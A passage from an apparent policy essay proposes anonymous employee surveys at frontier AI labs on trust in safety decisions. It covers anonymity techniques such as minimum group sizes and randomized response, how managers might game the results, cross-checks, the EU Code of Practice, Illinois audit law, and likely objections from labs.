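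Anyone who answers yes to question 8 could follow a link to a separate form, describe the problem and let the outside body pass the description to the board's safety committee. The form could collect specific warnings, like the two emails about monitoring that OpenAI's executives received before the Hugging Face breach.

### How published totals can expose a small team

Removing names doesn't make a survey anonymous. Suppose a lab publishes these answers from its safety staff but withholds those of its small incident response team:

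| Group | Replies | Replies expressing distrust |
|---|---|---|
| All safety staff | 46 | 20 |
| Model testing | 20 | 7 |
| Alignment research | 22 | 9 |
| Incident response | Withheld | Withheld |

Anyone can subtract the two published teams' results from the total and see that four incident responders replied and all four expressed distrust. Their manager can do the same, so their answers are no longer anonymous.

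The usual remedy is a minimum group size. If the minimum is ten, the body publishes no result based on fewer than ten replies and checks that nobody can work one out by subtraction. Here it could combine incident response with model testing and report that 11 of 24 replies expressed distrust. It would have to apply the same check to results by seniority, office or length of service, because a reader could combine those tables too.

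Even in a group of ten, a unanimous result reveals everyone's answer. The body could report "80% or more" instead of 100%, so that readers can't tell whether eight, nine or ten people gave that answer. Repeating the survey can also cast suspicion on individuals. If three of ten people express distrust in the spring, one person joins, and four of 11 express distrust in the summer, colleagues will suspect the newcomer, even though someone else may have changed their mind. For small groups, the body could combine several surveys into one yearly figure.

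Written comments are more likely than numerical answers to reveal who wrote them, because people have recognizable writing styles and mention events that only a few colleagues saw. OpenAI's security team has reportedly used ChatGPT to search for the source of leaks, and a lab could use a similar tool to compare survey comments with employees' old messages. The outside body should paraphrase comments and remove identifying details before anyone at the lab reads them.

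These protections can also hide a problem within a small team. In the example, the combined figure of 46% doesn't show that all four incident responders, who decide what to do when an alert goes off, distrust the leaders. The body could interview members of every safety team, so that an invitation wouldn't single anyone out, and describe the problem to the board without saying which team raised it.

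### Letting chance hide an answer

Some employees won't trust any promise of anonymity. Randomized response protects them by making each answer ambiguous. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the basic idea in 1965, and one later version requires only a die.

The survey asks, "Do you distrust our leaders' safety decisions?" Each employee rolls the die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers yes, and anyone who rolls a 6 answers no, whatever they think. Everyone else answers truthfully. One sixth of respondents therefore say yes because of the die, one sixth say no because of it, and two thirds give their real view. The body can estimate the true share like this:

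estimated share = (share who say yes − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

If 40% say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 35%. With 400 respondents, 160 would say yes, about 67 of them because they rolled a 1. An executive who saw one person's yes couldn't be sure what it meant. But the chance that this person distrusts the leaders would rise from 35% to about 73%, so the protection is only partial.

The method is also less precise than a direct question. With 400 respondents, its 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 5 for a direct question, and it would need about 950 respondents to match that. In a team of 20, the margin would be over 30 points, so the method is useful only for a whole lab or a very large department. Neither margin includes the error that arises if people who didn't reply hold different views from those who did.

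People also have to follow the instructions. An employee who trusts the leaders may hate answering yes to such a question just because they rolled a 1. If half of those who rolled a 1 said no instead, the estimate would fall from 35% to 22.5%. The die should be physical, because staff can't tell whether a digital one records their rolls.

A list experiment doesn't ask anyone to give a false answer. The body randomly divides the staff into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams in the past year", and reports how many are true without saying which. The other half sees the same four plus "I distrust our leaders' safety decisions". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, the difference suggests 30% distrust the leaders. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error would typically be about 20 percentage points. Anyone who reports that all five are true also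 reveals their distrust, so the four harmless statements should rarely all apply to the same person.

Both methods are too imprecise for routine use, but they are useful as an occasional test of whether people answer the ordinary survey honestly. Suppose 20% of 400 randomly chosen employees express distrust when asked directly, while randomized response gives an estimate of 35% for another 400. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. The most likely explanation is that some of the people asked directly hid their distrust.

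### How people could game the results

Managers will want good scores, especially if the survey makes the news. A manager might remind the team how much the result matters, or praise the company's safety record the day before the survey opens. The lab shouldn't tie anyone's pay to the score, because that would lead managers to do more of this. The survey could also ask employees whether anyone had suggested how to answer.

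Loyalty can distort answers even when nobody pressures employees. An employee with doubts may understate them because they think their lab is more careful than its competitors and that a bad headline would help a worse company. But an employee who wants governments to halt AI development has a reason to exaggerate their distrust. Asking about a particular decision reduces both problems somewhat, since people may find it harder to distort an answer about a specific event than a general rating.

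Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in a good result. Someone with $3 million in shares loses $30,000 if the price falls 1%. But in a survey with 5,000 replies, one answer changes the result by only 0.02 percentage points, so an individual gains almost nothing by lying. The greater danger is that, just before they can sell, colleagues will remind one another what a bad score might cost them all. The lab could weaken this incentive by setting the survey dates well in advance and holding each survey soon after employees have had a chance to sell.

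Employees could also coordinate their answers. In a survey with 2,000 replies, 100 people could move the company-wide result by at most 5 percentage points, but in a team with 20 replies, five people could move the team's result by 25. The body could look for bursts of identical questionnaires, but people who genuinely agree may also send in matching answers at about the same time, perhaps right after a meeting about the survey. It should report a suspicious pattern without deleting the answers, because otherwise a lab could dismiss real discontent as coordinated.

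### Checks that don't depend on the survey

Exit interviews by an outside interviewer are one way to check the survey results. If trust rises among current staff while more departing employees cite a safety decision, trust may be rising simply because distrustful employees are quitting. The outside body could estimate how much of the rise this explains by asking people who leave the same ten questions.

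Another check is whether people use the lab's reporting channels and what happens when they do. In *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for open whistleblowing policies, AIWI suggests that companies publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of those who report a concern later leave. AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral and found that none published such outcomes. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

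Anthropic should already have some of these figures, since it promises its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of its scaling policy. But according to AIWI, its published reporting policy covers only these suspected breaches, so a count from that channel alone would omit other safety concerns.

The time a lab takes to resolve concerns may be the most useful of these measures, because delay is harder to explain away than a low number of reports. But a lab that closes nine minor concerns in two days each and leaves a serious one open for a year still has a median time of two days. The lab should also publish how many concerns remain open after 90 days and how many of the people who raised a concern agree that the lab resolved it. Otherwise managers could improve the figures by closing difficult cases without fixing anything.

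If the survey shows high trust but reported concerns stay open for months and former employees describe pressure to keep quiet, readers should doubt the survey. If all three measures improve together, manipulation is a less plausible explanation, because managers would have had to influence current employees, former employees and the dated records of each concern.

### What the EU Code says about staff surveys

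The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to it promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the chapter gives seven examples of what would indicate one.

Anonymous staff surveys are one of the seven examples. As reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the example is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Other examples include active reporting channels and an absence of retaliation. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a lab could meet the commitment without running a survey.

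A survey that followed the indicator exactly would also miss much of what outsiders want to know. It would cover trust in speaking up but not trust in leaders' decisions, so a lab could get an excellent result even if most of its staff thought the latest release was reckless. The indicator includes no minimum response rate, no rule about who should run the survey and no requirement that the lab publish the results.

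The Code could still help regulators obtain survey results. Signatories have to keep records of how they manage severe risks and give those records to the EU's AI Office on request. If a lab cites a staff survey as evidence of a healthy risk culture, the AI Office could reasonably ask for the questions, the response rate and the answers.

### Whether audits in Illinois could cover trust

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the large AI developers it covers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York don't require independent audits, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the prominent exception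 among three otherwise similar state laws.

The Act doesn't mention staff surveys. The audit covers the section on the developer's safety framework, but the duty to provide an anonymous reporting channel is in a different section. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) interprets the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The narrower reading is closer to the text, and under it an auditor wouldn't have to examine whether anyone dares to use the channel.

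An auditor could still decide to ask employees. The framework has to describe the developer's internal governance, and the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority and resources, and suggests that controls could include documented procedures for escalating incidents. Staff may not trust even a well-documented procedure, and an auditor who reads only the document wouldn't find out.

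Auditors may be reluctant to go beyond what the law clearly requires. The technology trade group NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier model safety audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. This objection applies less to a staff survey, because survey methods are decades old and an auditor can check the invitations, response rates and calculations without judging whether a model is safe.

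A lab could make the audit cover its survey by writing the survey into its safety framework. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor would have to check whether the survey had taken place. If it hadn't, the lab could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The audit and the possible penalty would make the commitment much more believable than one in a blog post, but they also give the lab's lawyers a reason to leave the survey out of the framework.

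No lab appears to have committed to a survey like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed a plan by xAI to survey employees about future AI developments, but xAI seems to have dropped the plan. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, includes "employee escalation" as a way to identify incidents but no staff survey.

Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026 doesn't include a staff survey among its governance commitments either. The company does promise that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could find that Anthropic took every required step even if employees thought the resulting decisions were bad. Adding the ten questions to that review would be a fairly small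 change.

### Objections a lab might raise

Publishing the results on a fixed date should ease any worries executives have about leaks, because a leaker could give a journalist only a few days' head start. Without published results, reporters can continue to write that "many employees" are worried, and the lab will have no figure to answer with. A more serious concern is that competitors could use the results to recruit from unhappy teams. Reporting only on large groups reduces this risk, and competitors can probably already learn which teams are unhappy by talking to their members.

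Lawyers might object, correctly, that the survey would create evidence for lawsuits. If 45% of a lab's testers said in March that it restarted tests too quickly, and a restarted test caused a disaster in June, the victims' lawyers would quote the figure. The lab's best protection would be a written answer from April showing what it had done about the problem. Not asking the question wouldn't prevent damaging evidence, because employees also write emails, and the ones about OpenAI's monitoring reached the press.

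There is also some evidence that hearing complaints doesn't increase a company's legal trouble. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, so the study doesn't prove that a survey would prevent lawsuits.

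Security is the hardest objection to answer. A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen file showing which researchers distrusted their employer as a recruitment list. The EU Code's definition of insider threats includes "disgruntled employees". The safest approach is never to create such a file. If staff drew their codes from a box, the outside body wouldn't know who gave which answers, and it could delete the original comments after paraphrasing them. Staff could use a computer that never leaves the lab's premises to write any comments about secret work. Illinois already lets developers impose similar restrictions on auditors, including on-site review and limits on note-taking.

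Questions about recent decisions could also reveal an unreleased model. The staff questionnaire could use the model's internal name, and the public version could say "a model in internal testing". The outside body should make that change itself and disclose it, because a lab could otherwise cite secrecy to remove its most embarrassing decision from the survey.

A lab that still found the plan too risky could run two private trials to test the questions and the anonymity measures. It would need to announce the date of the first public survey in advance, because otherwise it could abandon the project after a bad trial without outsiders knowing.
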